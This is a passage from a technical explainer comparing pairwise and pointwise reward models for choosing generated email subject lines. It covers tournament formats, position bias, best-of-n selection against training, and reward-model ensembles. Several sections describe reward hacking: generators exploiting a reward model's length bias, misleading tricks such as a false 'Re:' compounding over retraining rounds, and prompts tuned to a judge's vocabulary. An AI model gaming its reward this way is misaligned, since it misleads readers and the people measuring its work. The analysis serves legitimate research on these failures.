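| Current winner meets each newcomer | 7 | 23% | 23% |
| Knockout | 7 | 27% | 27% |
| Round robin, most wins | 28 | about 33% | about 33% |
| Knockout, five votes per match | 35 | 45% | 27% |

If the selector's errors are independent each time it compares a pair, repeating each comparison and taking a majority vote works best. If the same pair always produces the same error, repetition doesn't help, but a round robin still does because each candidate meets several opponents. A trained model that gives a fixed output for each pair falls into this second case, so its team should vary the opponents instead of repeating comparisons.

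The gain from using a round robin instead of a knockout varied across published tests. On the legal chess move problems in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, a knockout among eight solutions picked a correct one 70.0% of the time, and a round robin 75.7%. A randomly chosen solution was right 57.3% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 80% of problems. The knockout therefore achieved 56% of the possible improvement over random choice, and the round robin 81%.

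The gain was much smaller in *Reward Reasoning Model*, which used Elo ratings to combine the results of a round robin. Elo, a system designed for chess, predicts that a candidate with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with this probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Elo rating uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. After each match, the winner gains points and the loser loses them, with larger changes for surprising results. On mathematics problems with eight answers each, Elo selection picked a correct answer 90.3% of the time and a knockout 90.0%. That small gain required a full round robin, which takes four times as many comparisons as a knockout. *Think Before You Score* (2026) avoids the extra comparisons by training on pairs but scoring each candidate separately.

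The random draw had little effect in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, where the chess result ranged from 68.7% to 71.3% over five brackets. Many problems had several correct solutions, so losing one early did not matter, and the judges preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one in 88% of matches. At that accuracy, even a single correct solution would win a knockout of eight 68% of the time, compared with 27% for the best subject line in the example above.

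A further weakness of a round robin is that the winner can change when the generator writes several versions of nearly the same line. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and beats a weak line C 70% of the time, while B beats C 85% of the time. With one copy of each, A has the higher average win rate, 65% to 62.5%. If the generator writes two more copies of C, B moves ahead, 74% to 67.5%, even though readers' preferences have not changed.

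*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that near-duplicates can distort the training of a Bradley-Terry model in a similar way. One remedy is to give a candidate less weight when others are similar to it. This requires a measure of similarity, but two subject lines that differ by one word may attract very different numbers of clicks.

### Cycles and bracket luck

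A tournament's result can depend on the bracket even if the reward model makes no random errors. Suppose three equally large groups of readers rank three subject lines as follows:

- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Suppose each reader has consistent preferences, but two-thirds of readers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The majority's preferences then form a cycle. No single score can represent them, because A would need a higher score than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

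A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of all three comparisons gives the lines equal scores. These scores correctly show that no line is best overall, but they hide the clear favourite in each pair. A pairwise model can represent those favourites, but luck then decides which line wins its tournament. In a knockout of three lines, the one that skips the first round always wins. If A skips it, for example, B beats C and then loses to A. If the current winner meets each newcomer instead, the last line to enter always wins.

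How often cycles occur in headline selection is unknown, but they are common enough in prompted judges to matter. Tripathi and colleagues found them in 10.8% of samples with a small Llama model and 7.6% with a larger one. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, 2% to 11% of groups of three solutions violated transitivity, depending on the judge and criterion. If a judge flipped a coin for every pair, 25% of groups of three would form a cycle. Eight candidates contain 56 groups of three, so a rate of 5% would mean about three cycles per post.

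Halpern and colleagues describe one response, the maximal lottery. It chooses at random, with probabilities set so that no other method of choosing would win more than half of its comparisons against it. In the example above, each line gets a probability of one-third. If one line beats every other, it gets a probability of 1. The randomness also helps a headline system because the log gains clicks on all three lines, with known propensities.

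### Position bias

A pairwise judge can also prefer a candidate because it appears first or second. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, one set of judges favoured the second of two GPT-5.2 solutions, choosing the first only 32% to 36% of the time. With another generator's answers to HMMT problems, the first solution won 68% of the time. A fixed correction for bias in one direction would therefore make some cases worse.

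Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, chose its own answer by majority vote on 21 of 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this to a preference for the first position but acknowledges that the judge may have preferred its own model's writing instead.

The usual safeguard is to show each pair in both orders and keep the verdict only if it stays the same. If it changes, the system records a tie or chooses at random. This doubles the number of judgements, from 7 to 14 for a knockout of eight. A trained pairwise model that outputs a score s(A, B) for "A is better" can use both orders more efficiently:

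P(A beats B) = σ([s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2)

Swapping A and B in this formula only reverses the sign inside σ, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. Shuffling pairs during training, as Nextdoor did, discourages a general preference for one position but does not guarantee a consistent answer for every pair.

The arrangement of matches can make position bias more damaging. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* keeps the current winner in first position and puts each newcomer second. If a judge chooses the second of two equally good candidates 65% of the time, the last of eight such candidates to enter wins 65% of the time, instead of the 12.5% that an equal chance would give. The method shuffles the candidates beforehand, so it does not favour any particular one, but the choice then depends mostly on luck.

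Judging each pair in both orders does not correct a preference for certain content. Tripathi et al. and Huo et al. combined judgements from both orders and still found the biases described above. If a judge wrongly prefers an assertive line in either position, its two verdicts agree, so the check does not catch the mistake.

### When more comparisons remove errors

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, prove that a knockout tournament's error rate can fall to zero if the generator sometimes writes a good candidate and the judge favours the better one more than half the time in every possible pairing of a good candidate with a bad one.

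Let g be the chance that a candidate is good, n the number of candidates, p the lowest chance that the judge favours a good candidate over a bad one, and K the number of independent votes in each match. Then:

P(a bad candidate wins) ≤ (1 − g)^n + ⌈log₂ n⌉ × exp(−2K(p − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that the generator wrote no good candidate. The second is an upper bound on the chance that the judge eliminates a good candidate in one of the ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. With eight candidates and p = 0.65, the second term falls below 5% at 91 votes per match. This bound covers the worst case, so fewer votes may be enough in practice.

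More surprisingly, adding candidates also works when each match has only one vote. If a share s of the candidates in one round is good and p is the same for every mixed pair, the share in the next round is:

s + (2p − 1) × s(1 − s)

If half the candidates are good and a good one beats a bad one with probability p = 0.65, the chance of a good winner is 72% with 8 candidates, 87% with 64 and 96% with 1,024. Picking a good candidate is much easier than finding the single best line, because when one good candidate loses early, others often remain.

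This result is compatible with the view that too much selection is the problem, because the guarantee depends on the second condition. It no longer applies if even one type of bad candidate usually beats the good ones. If the judge ranks alarming lines above all others, for example, adding candidates makes it more likely that an alarming line appears and wins, as in the earlier example of a rare flaw.

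Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, in which each candidate meets several random opponents and the one with the highest win rate is chosen. A league can tolerate some consistent mistakes. Suppose the best of eight lines always loses to one weak rival but beats the other six, while the rival loses to everyone else. A knockout has a one-in-seven chance of pairing the two in the first round, which eliminates the best line. In a full round robin, the best line still wins six of its seven matches. But a league still fails if a bad candidate has the highest average win rate, as the alarming line would.

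Repeating a comparison and taking the majority vote can strengthen a bias. If a judge prefers an alarming line to an accurate one 80% of the time, the majority of 11 votes will favour the alarming line about 99% of the time. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 votes matched the judge's own 50-vote verdict 95% of the time on average. Majority voting therefore helps remove randomness, but the 50-vote verdict may itself be wrong.

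### Teaching the model to ignore surface cues

Votes and better brackets can't remove a consistent preference for a surface cue, so a team has to change the criteria or the training data. For a prompted judge, it can add a specific criterion, such as whether a subject line accurately describes the post. Selection can respond to an explicit criterion without losing much of what the other judges measure. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments*, adding a judge for conciseness with three times the usual weight shortened the chosen AIME solutions by 13% to 16%, and accuracy fell by at most three problems in any test.

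The simplest change for a trained model is to remove pairs that make the cue too useful. At Meta, Nie and colleagues filtered out comparisons based on differences in features such as length and emoji count, to keep the reward model from relying on those features. This also removes some pairs in which the longer reply really was better.

Another approach adds training pairs in which the cue does not predict the winner. Robust reward model training (RRM), a 2024 method, does this by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. A response written for the prompt should beat an unrelated one regardless of style, and two unrelated responses count as a tie.

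Suppose one line in each of 1,000 training pairs contains an emoji, and that line wins 700 times. A model could be right 70% of the time by looking only for the emoji. If the team adds 2,000 pairs in which emoji are equally common among winners and losers, the same rule is right only 57% of the time. Training then pushes the model more toward learning whether the line fits the post, although the emoji still has some predictive value.

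*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* makes more targeted changes. A language model first identifies the qualities that should matter for a prompt, such as accuracy. The method then creates pairs that differ in one of these qualities, to teach the reward model to respond to it. It also creates pairs that differ mainly in other ways and labels them as ties. For a subject line, one version in the first kind of pair might give the wrong street, while the second kind might change only the punctuation.

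These methods are harder to apply to engagement data because someone has to decide which cues are irrelevant. If an emoji increases clicks, a model trained to ignore it will predict clicks less accurately. That may still be the right choice if the designer wants useful subject lines, but the designer can't determine that from the click log. The artificial pairs also have no click data, so their labels rest on assumptions about readers.

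### The test that is still needed

To settle the dispute for engagement-based selectors, a company would need to train pairwise and pointwise models on the same logs and compare their choices on real users. Nie and colleagues came close by training both kinds from the same language model on the same preferences. They used the pointwise model to train the chatbot and both models to evaluate new versions. But the preferences came from annotators, and both models influenced each live result, so the results could not show which format chose better. Nextdoor trained both formats on clicks but deployed only one.

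A direct test would give both models the same candidates, with two, five or sixteen per post. The pairwise model should compare each pair in both orders, and the company should choose the tournament method in advance. By the earlier estimate, detecting a 10% difference takes about 150,000 sends per group, so the six groups would need about 900,000 sends, or about 1,500 average Nextdoor posts. The company could save traffic by testing only posts on which the two models choose different lines, since the others can't reveal a difference.

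The results at different values of n would help to explain any gap. If comparing candidates helps the pairwise model detect real differences, its advantage should grow as the number of close rivals increases. If comparing them makes the model give more weight to irrelevant cues, it should fall further behind, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a line with the cue it overrates. The company would also need to track return visits and complaints, because misleading lines can also attract clicks.

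## Whether selecting is safer than training the generator on the winners

A company can use the same flawed reward model either to pick among candidates from a fixed generator or to train the generator to write more like the winners. Training cuts running costs, because best-of-16 needs sixteen generations for every message and a trained generator needs one. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a training method for this reason in *BOND* (2024). At Nextdoor the saving would be small, because one subject line was used in about 600 emails.

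Selection is arguably safer because best-of-n can return only texts that the generator already produces. If the generator never invents street names, a reward model error can't cause users to see an invented one. Training on the winners has no such limit in practice, because it can make the generator often produce texts that it almost never produced before.

### How far selection can move from the generator

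The usual measure of this movement is the KL divergence between the winners and the generator's ordinary output. As before, a winner's rank u has the density n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for an ordinary candidate. The divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The −1/n is the average of log u among winners. In nats, the unit for natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64.

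Many researchers, including Gao and colleagues, treated this formula as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact when the n candidates are unlikely to include duplicates. If the generator can write only two lines, each half of the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws. Subject lines are short and often repeat, so their true divergence may be well below the formula's value.

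Selection is also more strictly limited, because a text can win only if it is among the n candidates. Its share of winners is therefore at most n times its share of ordinary output. For example, best-of-4 can make a rare flaw at most four times as common.

### Why a small divergence can still do harm

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses a standard inequality to connect divergence with the reward model's errors. Let the error be the proxy reward minus true value, let M be the width of the range it can take, and let d be the divergence. Then:

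change in average error ≤ M × √(d/2)

With 4 candidates, the average error can grow by at most 56% of its full range. With 16 it can grow by at most 96%, and with 20 or more the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the error. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that the improvement in true reward likewise cannot exceed a multiple of the square root of the divergence.

In one of Wahi's examples, selection does a lot of damage while shifting the distribution of outputs only slightly. The generator has five possible outputs, and the most common one, which it writes half the time, is worthless. The reward model gives that output the highest score of the five, 0.90. With best-of-4, the worthless output wins 94% of the time, and average true value falls from 0.31 to 0.05. The divergence from the generator is only 0.49 nats because the worthless output was already common.

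Selection and training can also carry different risks at the same divergence. Suppose a generator writes a certain nonsense line once in a million attempts. Best-of-4 can raise this to four in a million at most. Training can raise it to 1 in 100 at a divergence of 0.08 nats, an eighth of the best-of-4 bound. If the reward model scores that line 1,000 points above the rest, this training raises the average score by 10 points without benefiting users.

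Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a generator trained under a divergence penalty can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward without becoming more useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, which is the safer case. But Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that hardly any imperfect proxy is safe when every possible behaviour is available. The case for selection therefore depends on the limited range of texts it can reach, and this protection lasts only while the generator stays the same.

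### When winners become training data

Suppose 1% of a generator's subject lines contain a surface trick, such as a false "Re:", and a line with the trick always beats a line without it. With four candidates per post, the trick appears in 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9% of winners. If the company then trains the generator to copy the winners exactly, 3.9% of its ordinary output contains the trick. Selecting from four candidates again raises the share among winners to 14.9%, and a third round, after retraining on those winners, raises it to 47.4%.

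Sessa and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that best-of-n from a generator that already copies best-of-n winners is the same as best-of-n² from the original. Three rounds with 4 candidates are therefore equivalent to one round with 64. Each new generator is at most 0.64 nats from the one before, but by the third round the winners can be 3.17 nats from the original. A team that compares each version only with its predecessor will miss this accumulated change.

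The example assumes that the trick is equally common on every post, that candidates are independent, that the reward model never changes, and that training copies the winners perfectly and uses no other data. Real training is less exact, and Nextdoor's generator mostly learned to copy the rule-based line. The trick may also lose sometimes. If it is worth 2 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the selector picks among the four lines with the probabilities their scores imply, the trick's shares over three rounds are 2.8%, 7.7% and 20%.

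Mixing in text from the original generator slows the trick's spread. In the next table, candidates that use the trick again win every time, and the company retrains the generator after each round.

| Training data | Winners with the trick, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator frozen) | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| One-fifth winners, the rest original text | 3.9% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 13% |
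| Half winners, half original text | 3.9% | 9.5% | 19% | 92% |
| Winners only | 3.9% | 15% | 47% | 100% |

The large difference between one-fifth and one-half agrees with a theorem in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), which studies a generator that retrains on the winner of every K candidates. The theorem limits how far the generator moves in total only when winners make up less than 1/K of the training data, or a quarter when K is 4. When the generator trains on winners alone, its average reward rises to the highest level the original generator could reach, and its outputs stop varying in reward. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the result to people whose tastes differ and fluctuate, and the expected reward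 still rises each round.

Ferbach and colleagues also tested this with an image generator trained on ten classes of image, such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 winners. The reward was a classifier's confidence that an image belonged to some class, no matter which. Although this reward did not explicitly favour any class, the classes' shares of the generated images became increasingly unequal. When the team mixed real images into the retraining data, the shares stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Retraining a headline generator on a selector's winners could similarly narrow it to a few styles that the reward model happens to score with confidence.

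### Generators trained on a small pairwise model's choices

Researchers have used PairRM, a pairwise reward model with 0.4 billion parameters, both to select replies and to train generators, so the two uses can be compared on real language models. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, started with Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot model. In each of three rounds, the current generator wrote five replies to each of about 20,000 prompts. PairRM compared the replies, and the team trained the generator on those with the highest and lowest average scores.

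They compared three training methods. DPO widens the gap between the winner's and the loser's probabilities, and IPO is a variant that aims for a gap of fixed size. SPPO, their own method, changes each reply's probability according to how far its win rate is from 50%. They also evaluated a DPO model that the company Snorkel trained with PairRM.

The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each system's reply to one by GPT-4 Turbo. This judge tends to favour long replies, so the last column estimates the win rate at equal length. *RainbowPO* (2024) explains that the estimate comes from fitting a regression on the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then setting that difference to zero.

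| System | Average length in characters | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 1,676 | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| Best-of-16 with PairRM | 1,529 | 17.9% | 22.5% |
| DPO, round 3 | 2,189 | 23.4% | 22.3% |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 2,736 | 30.2% | 26.4% |
| IPO, round 3 | 2,760 | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| SPPO, round 3 | 2,163 | 31.0% | 28.5% |

With the same reward model, selection made replies 9% shorter, while training made them 29% to 65% longer. IPO shows the clearest signs of reward hacking. PairRM ranked each new IPO version above the last, but IPO's win rate at equal length fell from 23.8% to 20.1% over the three rounds. Outside the training task, accuracy on school-level mathematics problems fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with DPO and to 37.5% with IPO, but rose to 42.7% with SPPO.

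Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited a preference for length in PairRM. That can't be the whole explanation, because a strong preference for length should also have made the best-of-16 winners longer. PairRM may favour length only in replies longer than the original generator usually wrote, or the training methods themselves may add length. *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) found the same trend toward longer replies in all the repeated DPO models it tested.

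Later work suggests that the form of the reward matters. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter generator at ByteDance. The reward was a pairwise model's probability that a new answer would beat a fixed reference answer, minus a small divergence penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an answer that already wins easily gains almost nothing from exploiting the reward model further. The generator trained this way averaged 52.3 on the company's tests, compared with 50.9 for one trained with ordinary PPO. Xu and colleagues credit part of the gain to less reward hacking, but the pairwise reward model may simply have been more accurate. A smaller version of it was right on 69.5% of the company's test pairs, compared with 65.8% for the pointwise model.

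They also found that selection can cause problems before training begins, when they picked each reference answer by best-of-n with a pointwise reward model. The final generator's average score rose from 39.2 to 41.7 as n went from 1 to 30, then fell to 41.2 at 50. They think the reward model's highest scores became unreliable, but a half-point drop could also be chance.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found a more specific fault in PairRM, which often gives extreme win probabilities to two replies that mean nearly the same thing. Their correction uses the similarity S of the two replies, measured from 0 to 1 by a separate model:

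corrected probability = 0.5 + (1 − S) × (original probability − 0.5)

If PairRM gives one reply a 95% chance of being better than the other and the similarity is 0.9, the corrected chance is 54.5%. The method also trains the generator to keep its internal representations of the winner and the loser apart.

With Llama-3-8B as the generator, ordinary SPPO got slightly worse from round 1 to round 3 on two chatbot tests, from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench and from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard. The corrected version improved on both, to 8.22 and 31.5. These differences are small, and the corrected version's replies still grew to 2,287 characters, compared with 2,066 for ordinary SPPO. The correction could also hide real differences between similar headlines, as could giving near-duplicates less weight in a tournament.

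Some reward errors can also harm training without affecting selection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a bad output a middling score can slow training, because the generator becomes more likely to produce that output and then stalls. In best-of-n, the same error does no harm as long as a better candidate scores higher.

### Adaptation through prompts

A generator's output can also shift toward the selector's preferences without any training. Suppose an editor reviews last month's winning subject lines, notices that many are questions, and adds "ask the reader a question" to the prompt. If this raises the share of candidates with an overrated style from 1% to 10%, best-of-4 will pick that style 34% of the time instead of 3.9%. The bound on divergence still holds relative to the generator with its new prompt, but after a year of such edits it doesn't limit the distance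 from the original system.

Wahi describes a production system that found defects and explained them, with an automated judge grading the explanations. A single prompt edit made the explanations use the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. This observation comes from Wahi's earlier work and was not part of a controlled comparison.

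*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares optimisation through weights, selection and prompts, but it contains no new experiments with language models. Its theorems include the inequality above and two propositions. One limits the reward model's overestimate if a known function of divergence limits the error. Under the other, if one method can produce everything that another can, its worst possible overestimate is at least as large. Neither shows that selection is generally safer than training, and a counterexample shows that a method that moves farther can have a smaller overestimate.

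The comparison of all three methods comes from the toy model with five outputs. In one version, the reward model overrates two rare, poor outputs. Selection raises true value from 0.31 to 0.68 with eight candidates, but true value then falls toward 0.10 as the number of candidates reaches thousands. With the stand-in for training, true value peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. With the stand-in for prompting, it ends at 0.60, but it falls to 0.04 when the reward model instead overrates the common worthless output. The final values depend on how far Wahi let each method go, so they can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that selection can end up worse than training when it chooses among enough candidates.

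One practical advantage of prompts is that people can read them, compare versions and undo changes. But reading an edit does not reveal its full effect, because one short instruction can change thousands of subject lines. A team can measure the effect by storing the prompt version with every candidate and regularly generating subject lines for a fixed set of posts. If the share of subject lines written as questions has tripled since January, the generator has adapted, even though nobody retrained it.

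### Keeping training in check

Supporters of training reply that these examples leave out its normal safeguards. The standard objective subtracts a penalty for divergence from a reference generator:

average reward − β × KL(trained generator, reference generator)

With a strong enough penalty, training can change the generator's output as little as selection does. Sessa and colleagues show that the output distribution of best-of-n is the solution to the penalized training problem when the reward is essentially the logarithm of a candidate's rank and the penalty weight β is 1/(n − 1). A generator trained perfectly on that reward with β = 1/3 would produce the same distribution of outputs as best-of-4.

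The penalty weakens if the reference moves with each round of retraining. Ferbach and colleagues show that when people choose among very many candidates, t rounds of retraining on their choices are equivalent to a single round of penalised training with β = 1/t. After ten rounds, the penalty is therefore a tenth of its original strength. To limit the total movement, a team has to keep measuring divergence from the original generator, but this limit also restricts real improvement.

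Fresh labels also help, because the trick is easier to detect once it is common. When 1% of candidates contain it, only about 2% of random pairs have it on just one side. At 15%, about 25% of pairs do, so new comparisons can quickly show that users dislike it. The results of Wolf and colleagues fit this, but fresh clicks won't correct a trick that users click on.

Labels from another flawed reward model can also reintroduce the flaw. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled new replies in each round of training under a divergence constraint. The generator did better than one trained only on old data, but after three rounds its win rate was 30.5% overall and 24.2% at equal length. The gap may reflect the labelling model's bias toward long replies.

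Training can avoid a known flaw if the objective penalises it directly. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added a length penalty after the first of three rounds. Replies stayed near 2,000 characters, and the win rate at equal length rose from 29.4% to 50.5%. Picking the best of 64 replies from the final generator then increased the average length from 2,045 to 2,340 characters, so selection does not always shorten replies as it did with PairRM. A length penalty is easy to add because length is easy to measure, but a false "Re:" needs its own rule, which can be written only after someone notices the problem.

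### Comparing the two at equal true gain

A fairer comparison of selection and training would adjust both until they give users the same benefit, then measure the harm each causes. Researchers often compare them at equal divergence instead, and Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n did very well by that measure. But at the same divergence, training can amplify a rare error far more than selection does, as the nonsense line shows.

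The PairRM results allow a rough version of this comparison, using the win rate at equal length as a proxy for true value. Best-of-16 reached 22.5% with replies of 1,529 characters. DPO reached 22.3% after three rounds, but its replies were 2,189 characters long and its mathematics was much worse. After one round, DPO and IPO had both reached 23.8%, with replies 3% and 1% longer than the original model's. Mathematics accuracy was 40.3% with DPO and 43.8% with IPO, close to the original 41.9%. By these measures, one round of training did about as little harm as selection, and most of the damage came from further rounds.

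A headline company could compare the two methods using the same original generator and reward model. One group of users would see best-of-n winners, a second would see single headlines from a generator trained on winners, and a third would see unselected headlines from the original generator. The company would first adjust the number of candidates and the amount of training until both methods produced the same gain in true value, such as return visits or headlines that readers endorse in a survey. It would then compare complaints, misleading headlines and variety of style on new users.

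Matching the gains would require a large test. Even if clicks were an acceptable measure of true value, estimating the difference between two groups to within 0.02 percentage points at a 1% click rate would take about 1.9 million sends per group. The test should also run for several rounds, with the generator in the training group trained on each new set of winners, because a single round would miss the compounding. The prompts must stay fixed in every group, since editors' changes to them could gradually introduce the same tricks into the supposedly frozen generator's output.

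## Whether several reward models catch each other's errors

Selection and training both go wrong when the reward model overrates certain candidates. To reduce this risk, a team can train several reward models (an ensemble) and combine their judgements. If separately trained models rarely share a flaw, then when one overrates subject lines with a false "Re:", the others should correct the error. But models trained on the same data may share the flaws that matter, in which case they would all overrate the same line.

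In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that a generator trained on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on a perfect one. The shortfall shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, so using four times as many models roughly halves it. But the proof assumes that the models are independent and that their errors average out to zero. A flaw that all the models share breaks that assumption, and the team leaves such flaws to future work.

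### Rules for combining the models

Let Rᵢ(a) be the score that model i gives candidate a, and let k be the number of models. Three rules are common:

mean: M(a) = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ(a)

minimum: the lowest of R₁(a), ..., R_k(a)

variance penalty: M(a) − λ × (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ(a) − M(a))²

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty a candidate receives when the models disagree about it. Pairwise models give win probabilities instead of scores. If pᵢ is model i's probability that A beats B, the team can average the probabilities and choose A if the average exceeds 50%, or give each model one vote and follow the majority.

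These rules can disagree, as in this example with three models and three subject lines:

| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The mean picks A because model 1 scores it so high, the minimum picks C, and the variance penalty picks B. If pairwise models gave the win probabilities that these scores imply under the Bradley-Terry formula, averaging them would also pick A, which would beat B with an average probability of 52% and C with 56%. A majority vote would pick B, which wins two votes to one against each of the others. If model 1's score for A is too high, the mean and the averaged probability both pass that error on to users. But if the score reflects a real strength that the other models'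 scores don't capture, the other rules discard that information.

The minimum and the variance penalty also need scores on a common scale. Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so each model's scores for a post's candidates can all be shifted by a different constant. These shifts don't affect which candidate has the highest mean, but they can change which has the highest minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. Win probabilities avoid the problem because the constant cancels within each pair.

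### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The error of the average then has this variance:

s² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 leaves 84% of the error variance of a single model. Adding more models shrinks only the uncorrelated part of the error, so the variance can't fall below 80%. The five models reduce variance only as much as k/[1 + (k − 1)r] = 1.2 independent models would, where k is the number of models and r is the correlation.

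*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that accuracy levels off in the same way. The last column below applies the paper's formula to a model that is right on 66.85% of pairs, like Nextdoor's, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 5 models | Variance left with 20 models | Accuracy of 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 53% | 71% |
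| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 68% |

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, extend this arithmetic to best-of-n. If v is the variance of the average error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the ensemble overstates its winner by at most this much on average, apart from any constant error that affects every candidate for the post equally:

√(2v log n)

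A team that moves from one reward model to five could therefore search 27 candidates instead of 16 with the same bound if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. If the errors are independent, it could search about a million.

Disagreement between the models reflects only the part of their error that they do not share. In the example with five models and a correlation of 0.8, the average variance between their scores is 0.16s², while the error of their mean has a variance of 0.84s². Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared part cannot be detected from the models' scores alone. If all five models overrate questions by 2 points, their scores are the same as if questions really were 2 points better. Only outside evidence, such as clicks from randomly chosen users, can distinguish the two cases.

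### Coste and Eisenstein

The two founding studies appeared about two months apart in 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used Gao and colleagues' method with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxy models of 44 million parameters each from the same pretrained language model, on the same 46,000 pairs. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which changed the order of the training data and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels.

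They then selected among up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules raised the final gold score over the average single model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. As the number of answers grew, the gold score did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. Four or five models worked noticeably better than three, and the ensembles still helped with larger reward models or more data.

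Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested whether it matters how the reward models in an ensemble come to differ. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste's did, and others whose members differed in pretraining.

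The next table shows how often the selected answer beat the generator's ordinary output when reward models of 3 billion parameters selected it using the mean rule. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences.

| Selector | Summaries, best-of-64 | Assistant replies, best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

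Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining helped more than ensembles with the same pretraining, although on the assistant task a second judge, a prompted language model, found no significant difference between them. Lower agreement among the models helps explain the advantage. When choosing among 16 summaries, two models with different pretraining picked the same one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two models with the same pretraining. All 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown how differently they choose.

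The failures appeared when the team used the ensembles to train a generator. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists, but after training about half of the generator's replies were lists. Summaries doubled in length. Generators trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because stating less leaves fewer chances to be wrong. The ensembles could not prevent these changes because all their members rewarded them.

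### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The two teams disagree less about best-of-n than their titles suggest. Both found that ensembles improve selection, and the shared flaws that Eisenstein and colleagues describe appeared in experiments that trained a generator. Coste and colleagues also found that ensembles alone did not fully stop the decline during training, but adding a small divergence penalty did.

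The gains are hard to compare in size. A percentage rise in a gold score depends on where the scale puts zero, and a win rate cannot exceed 100%. Coste and colleagues also measured their gains at 12,500 candidates, where single models had already passed their peak. Part of the improvement therefore came from avoiding a decline that a team could also have avoided by generating fewer candidates. With 64 candidates or fewer, there is less of this decline for a selector to prevent.

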